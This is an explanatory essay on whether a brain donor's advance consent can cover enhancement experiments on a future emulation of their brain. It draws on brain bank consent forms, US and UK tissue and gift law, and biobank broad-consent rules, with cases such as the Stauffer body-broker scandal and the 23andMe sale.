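# Can a brain donor's consent authorize experiments on their emulation?

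## What would a brain donor be agreeing to?

Whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain into software so closely that the software thinks and acts as that brain did. Anders Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) describes scanning the brain's structure in detail, then building a model of its physiology that, when run, has essentially the same internal causal structure as the original. This shared causal structure separates an emulation from a mere simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

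With present methods, a brain donor will be dead before any emulation of their brain runs, so they have to give any consent in advance. Suppose that Ruth is 71 and has terminal cancer. Staff at a research institute ask for her brain, explaining that they will preserve and scan it and that they hope one day to run the scan as software, though nobody yet knows how. She signs a form permitting "future research, including cognitive enhancement", and dies three weeks later. Nineteen years on, a team at the institute starts an emulation from her scan, finds that it can hold a conversation, and begins altering it to see whether its memory improves. The institute is the custodian, meaning that it holds the scan and can decide to run, copy, alter or delete any emulation made from it. Ruth clearly agreed to something, but it is much less clear that she agreed to this experiment, or that she was the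 right person to ask.

### From death to the experiment

The brain must first be preserved, and quickly, because its tissue starts to deteriorate when its blood supply fails, which can happen well before legal death. *Honey I shrunk the brain*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a preservation study, describes a 73-year-old cancer patient whose brain went through two days of low oxygen while he was dying, then three more hours without circulation before the procedure began. Costandi's *Afterlife* (2026) describes a method in which technicians pass aldehydes through the brain to fix its structure, then a concentrated antifreeze so that no ice forms as it cools. Results are better when the death is planned. An abstract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation suggests that a terminally ill patient could donate their brain after physician-assisted death, as a route to a model of the whole human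 brain. The company Nectome wants to work this way under Oregon's assisted-dying law. Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) reports ethicists' warnings that tying a commercial service to assisted death raises consent problems of its own, though these concern Ruth while she is alive and can still answer questions.

Scanning destroys the tissue, because technicians cut the fixed brain into sections some tens of nanometres thick and image each one, usually with an electron microscope. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports Sandberg's view that destroying a brain in order to upload it would amount to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Ruth is already dead, so she has less to lose, but if the scan goes badly it can't be repeated. During reconstruction, software traces each neuron through the stack of images and people correct the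 errors. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Someone could misuse this file, as they could misuse Ruth's medical records, but at this stage there is no new person who could be hurt.

That may change at calibration. A wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons but, as Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, not how strong each connection is, how long the signal takes or what the electrical properties of the cells are. Recordings from the living brain would help to fill those gaps. Without them, Zanichelli and colleagues write, modellers must infer the missing values from structure, which does not determine many of them. Nobody recorded Ruth's neurons one by one while she was alive, so the engineers will have to guess, run the model, look at what goes wrong, adjust and run it again. Calibration therefore consists of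 running the emulation many times with the wrong settings.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine what this could be like for an emulation. A fictional company builds an emulation, Emma, from scans of thousands of volunteers and tunes it by trial and error. After the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, Emma's mind resembles that of a person dreaming or in psychosis. By then she plausibly has fragmentary feelings and conscious thoughts. Coherent thinking takes another million years or so. Ruth's emulation might need far less tuning, because a scan of one brain is presumably a better start than the average of many brains used for Emma. Even so, calibration is the earliest step at which the institute could harm someone, and the emulation could not yet understand or answer questions. Carboncopies, a group that works on emulation,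 lists the discarding of imperfect emulations during model selection as an ethical issue.

All this assumes that software can have experiences. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, cites the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's argument that consciousness may depend on the particular hardware of neurons, in which case a copy of their functional organisation might feel nothing. If that is right, Ruth's form covers only computing, and the question of consent mostly goes away. Chomanski doesn't try to settle the matter, but he thinks the chance of success is high enough to deserve serious thought. That seems a reasonable basis here too, because an institute that wrongly assumed an emulation felt nothing would have experimented on a person.

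Once the emulation runs coherently, the team can connect it to a simulated body and talk to it. The team can also edit, copy and reset it, which no laboratory can do with a human volunteer. Editing changes the values that govern how the emulation's neurons behave. Copying starts several instances, or running copies, from one saved state; *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* lists fast, exact reproduction among the most basic features of software. Resetting returns an instance to an earlier state and erases everything it has lived through since. An instance might never learn that any of this had happened. Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, speaks of "undetectable violations such as illicit copying". Chomanski compares the situation to having a device hidden in someone's body that lets another person change their mood, intelligence or personality by remote control, or kill them, though Ruth's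 custodian would not need a device.

### What an enhancement experiment would involve

An enhancement experiment changes an emulation to learn whether the change improves some capacity, such as memory, speed, mood or motivation. Nobody has run one, so the examples are hypothetical.

In a memory experiment, for example, the team could save the emulation's state one morning and start twenty instances from it, each with a different setting for how readily connections strengthen with use in the hippocampus, a region the brain needs for forming new memories. All twenty study the same list of names and take the same test a simulated day later. The team records the best setting and deletes the instances. Some will have done worse than the original. An instance whose connections strengthen too easily might spend its one day of existence unable to stop remembering.

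Bradley and Saad's story is close to a worked example of an experiment on motivation. The company in it tests which mental states make Emma most useful, and finds that she does much bureaucratic work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a pleasant holiday. The company frequently rolls her back to earlier, more productive states. Bradley and Saad are writing about alignment, the attempt to give AI systems goals that are safe for people, but a team could use the same procedure on Ruth's emulation to find the mood in which it works longest without complaint.

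Changing the speed differs from the other changes because it alters how much time the instance experiences. At a thousand times normal speed, a one-day laboratory test lasts about two years and nine months for the instance. That could be welcome extra time or solitary confinement, depending on what the team has put in the simulated room. A Gizmodo article that draws on Sandberg's ideas raises the question of whether an emulation would have a right to live in real time.

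None of these is treatment. Ruth's emulation isn't ill, and the instance with the bad setting gets nothing in return. The benefit goes to later emulations, or to living people if the results carry over to them.

Emulations appeal to researchers because instances started from one saved state are identical until the team changes something, so a difference between their scores can be attributed to that change. Human volunteers differ in age, sleep, genes and history, and researchers need large groups to average out those differences. With an emulation, the team can also read the state of any simulated neuron, undo a failed edit and repeat a test from the same moment. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole brain emulation*, already saw emulation as a testing ground for neuroscience, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that clinicians see it as a quick way to test neurological and psychiatric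 interventions. According to the 2026 essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a real upload of an animal would let scientists run experiments that are impractical or impossible on the living animal and be confident that the results also held for it.

Results from an emulation carry over to people only if the emulation behaves as it does for the same internal reasons as a human brain. The closer it comes to that, the stronger the case that it has a mind. A team that relies on its emulation's fidelity to support its findings will therefore struggle to defend its methods by saying that the emulation has no mind.

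### What consent requires

Consent to research is valid only if the researchers disclose what they plan to do and what could go wrong, and the person understands it. The person must also have capacity, which is the ability to understand the decision, weigh it and communicate a choice. They must choose voluntarily, without pressure or undue reward, and remain free to withdraw. Ruth had capacity, and we can suppose that nobody pressured her, although an offer that hints at a second life may unduly influence a dying woman. Disclosure is weaker, because the experiments did not exist when she signed. Her understanding is doubtful for the same reason, since she may well have taken "cognitive enhancement" to mean drugs for other people's failing memories. Her freedom to withdraw ended when she died. If anyone can withdraw now, it is the emulation, which never signed. The staff could not have asked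 for its consent before starting it because, as Chomanski observes, an emulated mind can neither accept nor reject its own creation.

### How far the technology has got

No human emulation exists. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on creating one. They report that in 2025 the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. Teams were aiming for volumes ten times larger, which would be 2 to 3 per cent of the mouse brain. In a human sample of about the same size, proofreaders had finished 104 of about 16,000 neurons. A scan of a whole human brain would require at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes, of storage.

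Recording living brains is harder still. In no species has anyone recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time, and in mammals the obstacles are physical. Maps of structure are expected to stay ahead of recordings of function for the foreseeable future. It therefore makes sense to plan for Ruth's situation, in which there is a detailed scan but almost no record of the brain at work.

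In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly. Its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. About 140,000 simplified neurons, wired according to a real fly's connectome, exchange signals with a virtual body every 15 milliseconds. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and ready-made controllers move the legs. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that a few simple rules could replace the connectome and the video would look much the same. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* then reported that a network built on a worm's connectome could also drive a virtual fly's body. Lifelike behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a brain has been faithfully copied, and the same caution would apply to an emulation that chats fluently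 in Ruth's voice.

In September Google and the Janelia research campus published a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date. The map has over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware. Hobbyists soon made demonstrations of it playing video games, but Mineault found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and he concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. Google's researchers also mention continuing work on mice, but there is no whole mouse connectome yet.

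People can already hand over their brains for preservation, but experiments on their emulations may be a very long way off. About half a dozen companies offer to preserve brains or whole bodies, Costandi reports, and in a survey of more than 300 American physicians the median estimate was a 25.5 per cent chance that preservation under the right conditions could keep enough information for a future revival. Nectome's announcement, *Less Dead*, describes a method that the company says can preserve every synapse. It is meant for use after legal death, with the aim of revival. Bradley and Saad think that detailed human emulations may be decades away, if they ever come, though they add that AI could automate much of the research and bring the date forward. Either way, whoever drafts a form like Ruth's has to cover experiments that nobody can yet describe.

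### A question argued by analogy

Sandberg's survey is still the usual starting point for the ethics. According to the publisher's summary (Taylor & Francis, *Can software suffer?*, 2014), it covers whether emulations can suffer, when it is acceptable to stop or restart one, and what standing several parallel copies of one person would have. For animals, Sandberg proposes a principle of analogy, in which the treatment of the living animal guides the treatment of the virtual one. He reasons similarly about people. In a passage that BioEdge quotes, he argues that if doctors may not let a human patient in some condition die, nobody may switch off an emulation in that condition either, and laboratories could end up with many impaired "patients" who need resources and contribute nothing to the research. On that view, Ruth's institute may take on a long duty of care as soon as it starts calibrating,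 and her form doesn't provide for it.

Hardly any literature directly addresses whether a donor's signature can authorize experiments on the emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave out ethics. Chomanski writes about the creation of emulated minds. He thinks the general moral theories are too controversial to build on, so he reasons from cases on which nearly everyone agrees to the disputed one. The same approach suits Ruth's form. People already consent to things they will not be there to judge when they leave their brains to science, give samples to biobanks for studies not yet designed, or write instructions about research for a time when dementia has taken their capacity. Each practice has rules and arguments that people have had to test on real cases. Brain donation is the closest in outward form. The Allen Institute's *So you want to donate your brain to science* describes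 one donor, Monte Strohl, who hoped that his brain would help others with neurodegenerative conditions. Ruth could have signed for the same reason.

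## What do today's brain donations authorize, and what happens to that consent after death?

If Ruth had left her brain to an ordinary brain bank, the paperwork would have looked much like the institute's. A brain bank stores tissue from people who have died and sends samples to researchers who apply for them. In the United States, the NIH NeuroBioBank, funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), has offered access to such tissue through seven repositories since 2013. Future donors register online with the Brain Donor Project (2026), which connects each of them with one of the banks. When a donor dies, someone notifies the bank, which arranges transport. Staff remove the brain without disfiguring the body, release the body to the family and later report any disease they found in the tissue.

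Because donors can't report their own deaths, banks want relatives' support, whatever the law says about who decides. Parkinson's UK (2024) sends future donors a consent form for themselves and a separate agreement for their next of kin, who confirm that they understand and support the donation. Donors sign Newcastle Brain Tissue Resource's *Brain and Spinal Cord donation* (2024) while alive, and after the death a representative confirms that, as far as they know, the consent still stands. Only relatives or other legal representatives complete Harvard Brain Tissue Resource Center's *Postmortem Authorization for Brain Donation* (2023). The bank needs the brain within 24 hours, and staff can go through the form by telephone, so relatives may be deciding on the day of the death.

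### What people sign

The Newcastle and Harvard forms are fairly typical, and they differ most on who can withdraw and when.

| | Harvard Brain Tissue Resource Center | Newcastle Brain Tissue Resource |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "mainly to study brain health and disease", possibly other studies | "ethically approved studies of neurodegenerative disease", but also "any research agreed by the Management Committee" |
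| Genetic data | De-identified results go into databases that anyone can use | Donor initials a separate box for genetic analysis |
| Growing cells | The bank or researchers may make cell lines from skin or brain | Donor acknowledges that researchers may grow cells from the samples |
| Companies | May receive samples and sell products based on them; no plans to pay the family | Donor initials a separate box; no payment to donor or family |
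| Withdrawal | By the relative who signed, at any time, except for tissue and data already sent out | By the donor or their representative, until the donation takes place |

Both forms describe a purpose most donors would recognise, the study of brain disease, and then add a much wider permission. Other banks do the same. Parkinson's UK (2020) asks for tissue "for respectful and ethical use in research, including genetic analysis". The Netherlands Brain Bank (2024) stores material indefinitely for research on neurological and psychiatric disease and on normal brain function. Harvard's staff tell relatives that researchers around the world will use the shared data for "countless future studies", and admit that they cannot predict how people will use genetic information.

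Researchers who obtain tissue from the American network sign the NIH NeuroBioBank's *Material Transfer Agreement* (2023), which describes the donors' permission as "authorization for broad future research use". The researchers' own permission is much narrower. They may use the tissue only for the project they described, may not pass it on without permission, and may not try to identify or contact the donor. But they must also publish their results, and the NIH expects them to put the underlying data in a public repository. If one of these projects had scanned Ruth's brain, the team would have been under pressure to release the scan, and a second team could then have downloaded it and tried to run it without signing the agreement. The promise of anonymity would also have been hard to keep, because an emulation that remembers being Ruth could tell people who she was.

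European banks have stricter principles on paper. The BNE Consortium's *Code of Conduct* (2008), adopted by a network of European brain banks, requires banks to ensure that material is used for the purpose for which the donor gave it. Donors may restrict its use, and may later narrow or withdraw their consent. Before releasing material, the bank checks the request against what the donor agreed to. Newcastle's form also has a space for requests and concerns. A donor could write "no emulation" there, but only if she had thought of it, and the staff who explain the form have no reason to mention it.

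### The law of gifts

American states treat a donated brain as an anatomical gift, which is a donation of all or part of a human body, taking effect after death, for transplantation, therapy, research or education. The Uniform Anatomical Gift Act is a model law for states, and 47 have enacted the 2006 version, according to the Organ Donation Alliance. The Maine Legislature's *An Act To Adopt the Revised Uniform Anatomical Gift Act* (2007) prints it with the drafters' comments. Relatives cannot revoke a gift that the donor made in life. If someone dies without having made a gift or signed a refusal, the decision passes to their health-care agent, then their spouse, then their adult children, and then other people in a set order.

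This is hard to reconcile with Harvard's form, where relatives read that a person may request donation but that the decision belongs to the family. Under the 2006 act, that is true only if the dead person left no valid gift. The drafters were reacting against the practice of asking families to confirm what a donor had already decided. Ruth signed for herself, so under the act the institute did not need her children's approval to take her brain, and they could not have stopped it.

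The drafters describe research as testing and observing to gain general knowledge, and an enhancement experiment would easily fit that description. But they did not try to decide which kinds of research are acceptable, and in their comments they call the act "silent on the nature of the research to be performed". For example, it neither authorizes nor forbids somatic cell nuclear transfer, the technique used in cloning. The drafters left such questions to other laws because of the moral and scientific difficulties. Cloning is the closest parallel to emulation in gift law, since it could use a dead person's tissue to start a new life. If a gift "for research" does not settle whether scientists may attempt cloning, it can hardly settle whether they may start an emulation from a brain scan.

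Under the act, general consent also has a narrow scope. If a driver's licence identifies its holder just as an organ donor, the gift can be used only for transplantation or therapy. Anyone who wants their body to go to research has to be more specific.

The United Kingdom's *Human Tissue Act 2004* requires consent to remove, store or use tissue from the dead for research, and anyone who knowingly goes ahead without it risks up to three years in prison. A decision the person made in life, whether yes or no, comes first. If they made none, the choice passes to a representative they appointed for the purpose, and then to relatives or others close to them. According to the MRC Regulatory Support Centre's *Research and the Human Tissue Act 2004* (2019), these rules apply in England, Wales and Northern Ireland and cover research into disorders "or the functioning, of the human body". A study of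 memory would probably qualify even if it aimed to improve healthy memories.

Two details of the British act are relevant to Ruth. First, consent to ordinary research after death needs no particular form, but publicly displaying an adult's body requires that person's own written consent, signed in front of a witness or contained in a will, and relatives cannot give it for them. Parliament evidently thought that some uses of the dead require more explicit consent than others, and running an emulation seems to warrant it more than an exhibition does. Second, the consent requirement does not cover imported bodies and tissue, so under this part of the act a British laboratory could work on a brain from abroad whose donor had agreed to nothing.

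### Research on the dead

American rules on research ethics offer Ruth even less. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines a human subject as "a living individual" about whom an investigator obtains information or specimens, so its requirements for informed consent and ethics board review end at death. The University of Wisconsin–Madison IRB Office tells researchers that they need not apply for ethics review of a study that uses only information or specimens from dead people. The federal provision for broad consent to future research doesn't help Ruth either, because it also concerns material from the living.

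Banks do more than this minimum. Ethics boards at the NeuroBioBank's sites approve the consent procedures, and when a site enrols living donors, federal rules count the enrolment as research with human subjects. Ruth was therefore protected as a research subject when she signed, but lost that protection when she died three weeks later. Some privacy protection lasts longer. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics and compliance, notes that the US health privacy rule generally covers a person's identifiable records for 50 years after death if an organization subject to the rule, or one of its business associates, holds them.

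Nineteen years after Ruth's death, the institute starts the emulation. If the emulation is not a living individual, the team can run its memory experiment without going to an ethics board, as it could with a study of stained tissue. If it is a living individual, it is a new research subject, and the rules require its informed consent or a recognised ground for doing without it. Ruth's anatomical gift is neither, so her signature is enough only if the emulation is not a living individual.

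### Tissue, data or neither

A preserved brain and the slices cut from it are tissue, but a scan of them is not. The British act covers "relevant material", which must consist of or include cells, as the University of Sunderland's *The Human Tissue Act* explains, and an image file contains no cells. The Human Tissue Authority's *Filming or photographing of bodies or body parts that have been donated* (2023) advises medical schools that making and displaying images falls outside the act, although the regulator still expects them to protect the dignity of the dead. The American gift act is similarly limited to organs, eyes, tissue and whole bodies. Under these laws, the institute would therefore need consent to keep a box of Ruth's brain slices, but not to copy the file made from them.

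Cell lines are a closer parallel to an emulation because they can keep growing after the donor dies. The European code covers donated cells together with their progeny and unmodified derivatives, so a culture descended from Ruth's neurons would still fall under her consent. The NeuroBioBank's agreement also has a category for "modifications", new substances such as stem cells that researchers make from the tissue and may own. Both definitions depend on physical descent from the donated tissue, and nobody drafting these documents had in mind an emulation, which descends from the brain through information.

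The remaining option is to treat the scan as data. It is information about Ruth, detailed enough to identify her and perhaps to reveal what she remembered. A bank could reasonably handle it as the most sensitive kind of medical record and apply its rules on coding, access and sharing. But those rules protect against disclosure. A custodian could follow them by encrypting the scan, admitting only authorised staff and logging each use, and still run an emulation in misery for what it experiences as ten years.

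It therefore makes sense to classify the scan and the running emulation separately. The scan counts as data, but the conditions attached to the tissue should still apply to it, because a custodian should not be able to escape a donor's restrictions by scanning the tissue. The running emulation, if it can experience anything, is neither tissue nor data, and the word "scan" on a consent form doesn't cover it. The Dutch bank's form already mentions scanning the brain, but it means an MRI, which the bank takes mostly in cases of multiple sclerosis.

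### When a donation changes hands

Even a well-drafted consent works only if whoever later holds the material follows it. Doris Stauffer had Alzheimer's disease and died in Arizona in 2013. Her son Jim hoped that scientists would study her brain, so he gave her body to Biological Resource Center, a company that supplied donated bodies for research and training. Reuters reported in 2016 that he signed a form permitting medical research and ticked a box refusing military, traffic-safety and other non-medical experiments. Her brain never went to Alzheimer's research. The company cremated one of her hands, sent Jim the ashes and sold the rest of her body to a project for the US Army, whose researchers used it to measure the damage done by roadside bombs.

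Reuters found that at least 20 other bodies were used in the same blast tests without permission from the donors or their relatives. Army officials told Reuters that they never received the consent forms and relied on the company's assurances. In 2019, an Arizona jury awarded $58 million to ten of the people who sued the company and its owner over its treatment of donated bodies.

The form asked the right question and Jim Stauffer answered it, so vague wording was not the problem. The company kept his refusal in its files and sent his mother's body to people who had never read it. A brain scan can be shared much more widely than a body, and each copy can become separated from the conditions of consent. The scandal came to light partly because transferring bodies creates records, such as shipping documents and invoices. A second copy of Ruth's scan on another server might leave no record that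 her family could find.

Efforts to regulate the trade in bodies are still under way. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0087* would have the state license organisations that handle donations for purposes other than transplants, but in February 2026 the bill was still with a Senate committee. *Organ Donation from Unrepresented Decedents* (2025) reports that a study committee of the Uniform Law Commission, which drafted the gift act, is also looking at safeguards for such organisations. Both efforts concern anatomical material, so they probably would not cover a scan.

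The 23andMe case is closer to Ruth's because it involved the transfer of information. The company sold DNA tests by post and held data on about 15 million people when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Customers had accepted a privacy statement that allowed the company to transfer their information to a new owner in a bankruptcy or sale, and said the statement would continue to apply. Most had also separately agreed to let researchers use their data. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, wrote that any buyer should be bound by the company's promises. More than two dozen states sued, arguing that the company could not sell genetic data without each customer's express consent. The court appointed an ombudsman to examine how a sale would affect customers' privacy.

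In June the judge approved a $305 million sale to TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit founded by 23andMe co-founder Anne Wojcicki. TTAM agreed to keep the existing privacy policies, let customers delete their data or leave research at any time, and notify them before the sale closed. By then about 1.9 million people had asked to have their data deleted.

The original terms mostly survived in this case, but customers lost their choice of custodian. They had agreed to that in a document that few are likely to have read closely. They were protected mainly because they were alive to hear the news and could ask the company to delete their data. Ruth could do neither if her institute went bankrupt after her death. Her emulation might be the only party with a personal interest in objecting, and the buyer would have acquired it along with the servers.

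### Contracts for people who hope to come back

Some people sign over their brains because they want to live again. Costandi reports that the Cryonics Institute in Michigan charges $28,000 to $45,000 to preserve a body and calls the more than 250 people in its care "patients". Nectome's founder expects that people will eventually be able to digitise a preserved brain and emulate the person's mind. Unlike research donors, people who sign up with these companies are paying for a service to themselves.

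The law has not followed them. Alcor, another of the older cryonics organisations, has its members sign an anatomical donation so that it can lawfully take charge of them after death. Cerullo (2016), in *The Ethics of Exponential Life Extension through Brain Preservation*, observes that frozen people count as anatomical donations and have no rights. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) notes that no preservation procedure has ever received regulatory approval as a medical therapy. Legally, then, a preserved "patient" is in much the same position as Ruth.

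Cerullo thinks this is a mistake. He uses an information-theoretic definition of death, on which a person is dead only when nobody could, even in principle, recover the brain structures that hold their memory and personality. He then argues that the connectome holds everything that matters for identity. Patients whose brains have gone electrically silent during deep cooling have recovered as themselves, so he concludes that identity doesn't depend on continuous brain activity. If chemical preservation keeps the structure and emulation can later restart the mind, then by his definition the person never died, and preservation is a life-saving procedure. He holds that patients may choose or refuse such procedures unless the choice would seriously harm others. He considers the likely harms, such as unequal access, strain on resources and pressure on people to sign up, and finds none serious enough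 to override the patient's choice.

Much of this rests on assumptions that Cerullo states openly. He assumes that trials have shown the method works on human brains, and he mostly leaves the question of whether an emulation preserves identity to other writers. McKenzie and colleagues found that practitioners in his field thought emulation was the revival method most likely to arrive first, but were divided on whether it would revive anyone. A customer who hoped to wake up in a repaired body might reasonably say that she had not paid to have a copy run.

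But if Cerullo is right, his argument helps the emulation more than the experimenter. If Ruth is a patient, starting her emulation is an attempt to treat her, and her earlier agreement could cover it as a patient's consent covers risky surgery under anaesthetic. Some of the bad runs during calibration might count as risks of the treatment. Editing twenty copies to see which best remembers a list of names would not be part of the treatment, because it does nothing to bring her back. Doctors may not use a patient's consent to an operation as consent to an unrelated study, and a contract for revival likewise does not authorize enhancement experiments.

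Cerullo also reassures people that if society never revives them, they are no worse off than if they had declined preservation. That is true if they stay in storage, but a custodian could instead start them up and experiment on them, and that existence could be worse than none. Anyone offering preservation for revival therefore has to tell customers about that possibility as well as the chance that they are never revived.

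### Could any of these forms cover an emulation?

From the wording of the consent forms alone, a lawyer for the institute could make a respectable case that they authorize experiments on an emulation. Newcastle donors agree to any research that the management committee accepts, including research abroad or with commercial partners. Relatives who sign Harvard's form agree to countless future studies. Neither form excludes computing, simulation or work on healthy memory, and people who give their brains to neuroscience would expect someone to make a connectome. The forms can reasonably cover preserving a brain, slicing it, imaging it, tracing its connections and, with the usual precautions, sharing the map. They would probably also cover running a model of an isolated circuit that nobody seriously supposes could feel anything.

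The rest of the paperwork suggests that consent does not extend to emulation. Newcastle donors initial separate boxes for genetic analysis, use by companies and projects involving animals, and they are told that researchers may grow their cells in a dish. Banks single out these uses because some donors would object to them. A bank that mentions even cell growth cannot plausibly treat silence as agreement to running an emulation that remembers the donor's childhood. The Newcastle hospital also says it will usually incinerate tissue that is of no further use, and the NIH's researchers promise never to contact the donor. These clauses cover the handling of remains, and neither side could have understood them as terms for a person's future existence.

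Ruth's form is a harder case because it mentions cognitive enhancement, and the staff told her they hoped to run the scan. She agreed to an attempt at emulation, which no donor to the Newcastle or Harvard bank has done. It is much less clear that she agreed to have the emulation altered, since she may have taken "cognitive enhancement" to mean drugs for living patients, and nobody asked her. This matters if the emulation can feel anything, because the institute is relying on the most convenient reading of a phrase that Ruth had three weeks to think about and can no longer clarify.

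## How far can one consent cover research that has not yet been designed?

No member of staff could have described the memory experiment to Ruth, because nobody designed it until nineteen years after she died. Biobanks face the same problem. They store blood, tissue and health data for research, sometimes from hundreds of thousands of people, and when a donor gives a sample, nobody has yet thought of most of the studies that will use it. Biobanks usually ask for consent once, in general terms. There is a serious argument that this still counts as informed consent, and if it also applies to emulations, the vagueness of Ruth's form may matter less than it seems.

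### What a biobank may do with one tube of blood

Suppose Ruth, at 50, gave a tube of blood for a diabetes study. What the biobank could later do with it would depend on the kind of consent she gave. The definitions below mostly follow *It is an entrustment* (Tindana, Molyneux and colleagues, 2017) and *Broad consent for biobanks is best* (Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues, 2019).

| Consent | What the bank may do with the blood | Who decides about a new study |
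|---|---|---|
| Specific | Use it in the diabetes study and nothing else | Ruth, each time |
| Tiered | Use it in the categories she ticked, such as cancer research | The bank, by matching the study to her categories |
| Broad | Use it in later studies within limits stated at the start | An ethics committee |
| Blanket | Use it in any study at any time | Nobody outside the bank |
| Dynamic | Use it as her current online settings allow | Ruth, online, as often as she has chosen |

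Some writers call any open-ended consent "blanket" even when a committee reviews each study. Dynamic consent is a way of collecting consent, since donors can use a website to give specific, tiered or broad consent equally well. Meta-consent lets donors choose how they want to be asked. Ruth might want the bank to contact her about every study with a military use, but give a single consent to all publicly funded health research.

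Tiered consent can fail as a compromise because the research each category covers changes over time. Mikkelsen and colleagues imagine a donor who agrees to cancer research on the unspoken assumption that it won't involve cloning human tissue. Cloning later becomes important in some cancer research, and the bank, which recorded only her choice of category, provides her sample for it. An institute that relied on a ticked box for "cognitive enhancement" could misjudge what a donor had agreed to in the same way.

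### Why biobanks stopped asking each time

Until the 1990s, researchers normally sought consent for each study. That became impractical when biobanks began keeping samples for decades and supplying the same ones to dozens or hundreds of new projects a year. Contacting every donor costs money that could have gone to research, and donors who don't reply leave gaps that can bias the results. Those who do reply may tire of the requests and stop reading them. Yet biobanks are valuable because their samples can be reused, and one of Mikkelsen and colleagues' examples is a study of whether taking folic acid in pregnancy is related to autism in children.

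Asking donors for consent again is especially hard for banks that work with dying people or people with dementia, and impossible for a brain bank, because its donors have died. The institute could have obtained specific consent from Ruth only by planning its experiments before she died. This is a strong practical reason for broad consent, but the fact that the research could not happen without it doesn't mean that Ruth agreed to the research.

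### The American conditions

Since 2018 the Common Rule, which governs federally supported research on people in the United States, has offered broad consent as an alternative to the ordinary kind. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), it applies only to storing, maintaining and reusing identifiable private information or identifiable biospecimens that someone collected for another purpose. It can't replace ordinary consent to a drug trial, or to anything else that researchers do to a living volunteer. Anyone asked for broad consent must be told:

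- the foreseeable risks and expected benefits, how far the bank will keep their records confidential, and that they may refuse or stop without penalty;
- the general types of research, in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the consent to permit the studies that follow;
- what information or specimens researchers might use, whether the bank might share them, and with what kinds of institution;
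- how long the bank may keep and use them, which can be indefinitely;
- that they won't hear about particular studies, some of which they might have refused, unless the bank intends to inform them;
- that they may not receive results relevant to their health, unless the bank will always disclose these;
- whom to contact with questions or after a research-related harm;
- where relevant, whether anyone may profit from their specimens, whether they will share in the profit, and whether researchers may sequence their whole genome.

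An ethics board may not drop or alter any of these items. Ruth's form, with its single phrase about future research and cognitive enhancement, would fail on nearly all of them. The rule doesn't apply to brains taken after death, but it is a fair guide to what American regulators think people need to know before agreeing to unspecified studies of a stored sample.

In 2017 a committee that advises the US health department, HHS, recommended that forms also give examples of controversial uses, such as creating cell lines or studying abortion. The committee warned against trying to list everything, because no list could be complete and donors might think it was. A form for brain donors that followed this advice would have to mention emulation.

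The rule is easy to avoid, however. If someone refuses broad consent, an ethics board cannot waive consent for research on their identifiable material, but the same committee pointed out that researchers could remove the identifiers and proceed without asking. The University of Oregon's *Broad Consent* explains that its ethics board has no plans to use broad consent, because tracking each person's consent would take a sophisticated system and the older routes remain open.

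### International and European conditions

International guidelines rely more on the institution that holds the samples than on the consent form. *Collection, storage and use of biological materials and related data* (Mahaisavariya, 2018) reproduces the section on stored tissue from the guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), as revised in 2016. That section accepts specific or broad consent. For tissue left over from treatment, it also accepts an informed opt-out, which lets the bank use the material unless the patient objects. The people who wrote the guidelines, quoted by the European biobank network BBMRI-ERIC, call broad consent "consent for governance". Donors give up control over individual studies, and a system of oversight is supposed to compensate.

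The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Taipei on Ethical Considerations regarding Health Databases and Biobanks* (2016) is more specific about what that system must include. It covers samples from the dead as well as the living, so it would apply to Ruth's brain. Consent to indefinite uses is valid only if donors know the bank's purpose, the risks, who can have access, how the bank protects privacy, who governs it, and any commercial use or transfer to other institutions. The bank must also have a plan for closure or a change of owner. Donors can change or withdraw their consent to future uses at any time. An ethics committee must approve each use and check whether the original consent is sufficient for it.

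One paragraph of the declaration comes close to covering emulation. It says that if a bank holds material from people who were unable to consent, and they later gain or regain capacity, the bank should make reasonable efforts to ask for their consent. This was presumably meant for children who grow up and patients who recover. Ruth had capacity when she signed, so the paragraph doesn't strictly cover her, and it is disputed whether her emulation would be Ruth at all. But the reasoning is that a bank should not keep relying on someone's inability to answer once that inability has ended, and this applies as soon as the emulation can hold a conversation, because the institute can then ask it.

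The Declaration of Taipei has gained some standing since 2016. The 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, the WMA's main statement on research ethics, refers to it for the first time, according to Espí (2025) in *Ethics in Data-driven Research*. The WMA is now revising the Taipei declaration, partly because of advances in AI and genomics. The WMA's *Advancing Equity and Ethical Governance in Health Data and Biobanks* (2026) describes a third expert meeting on the new text, held in June.

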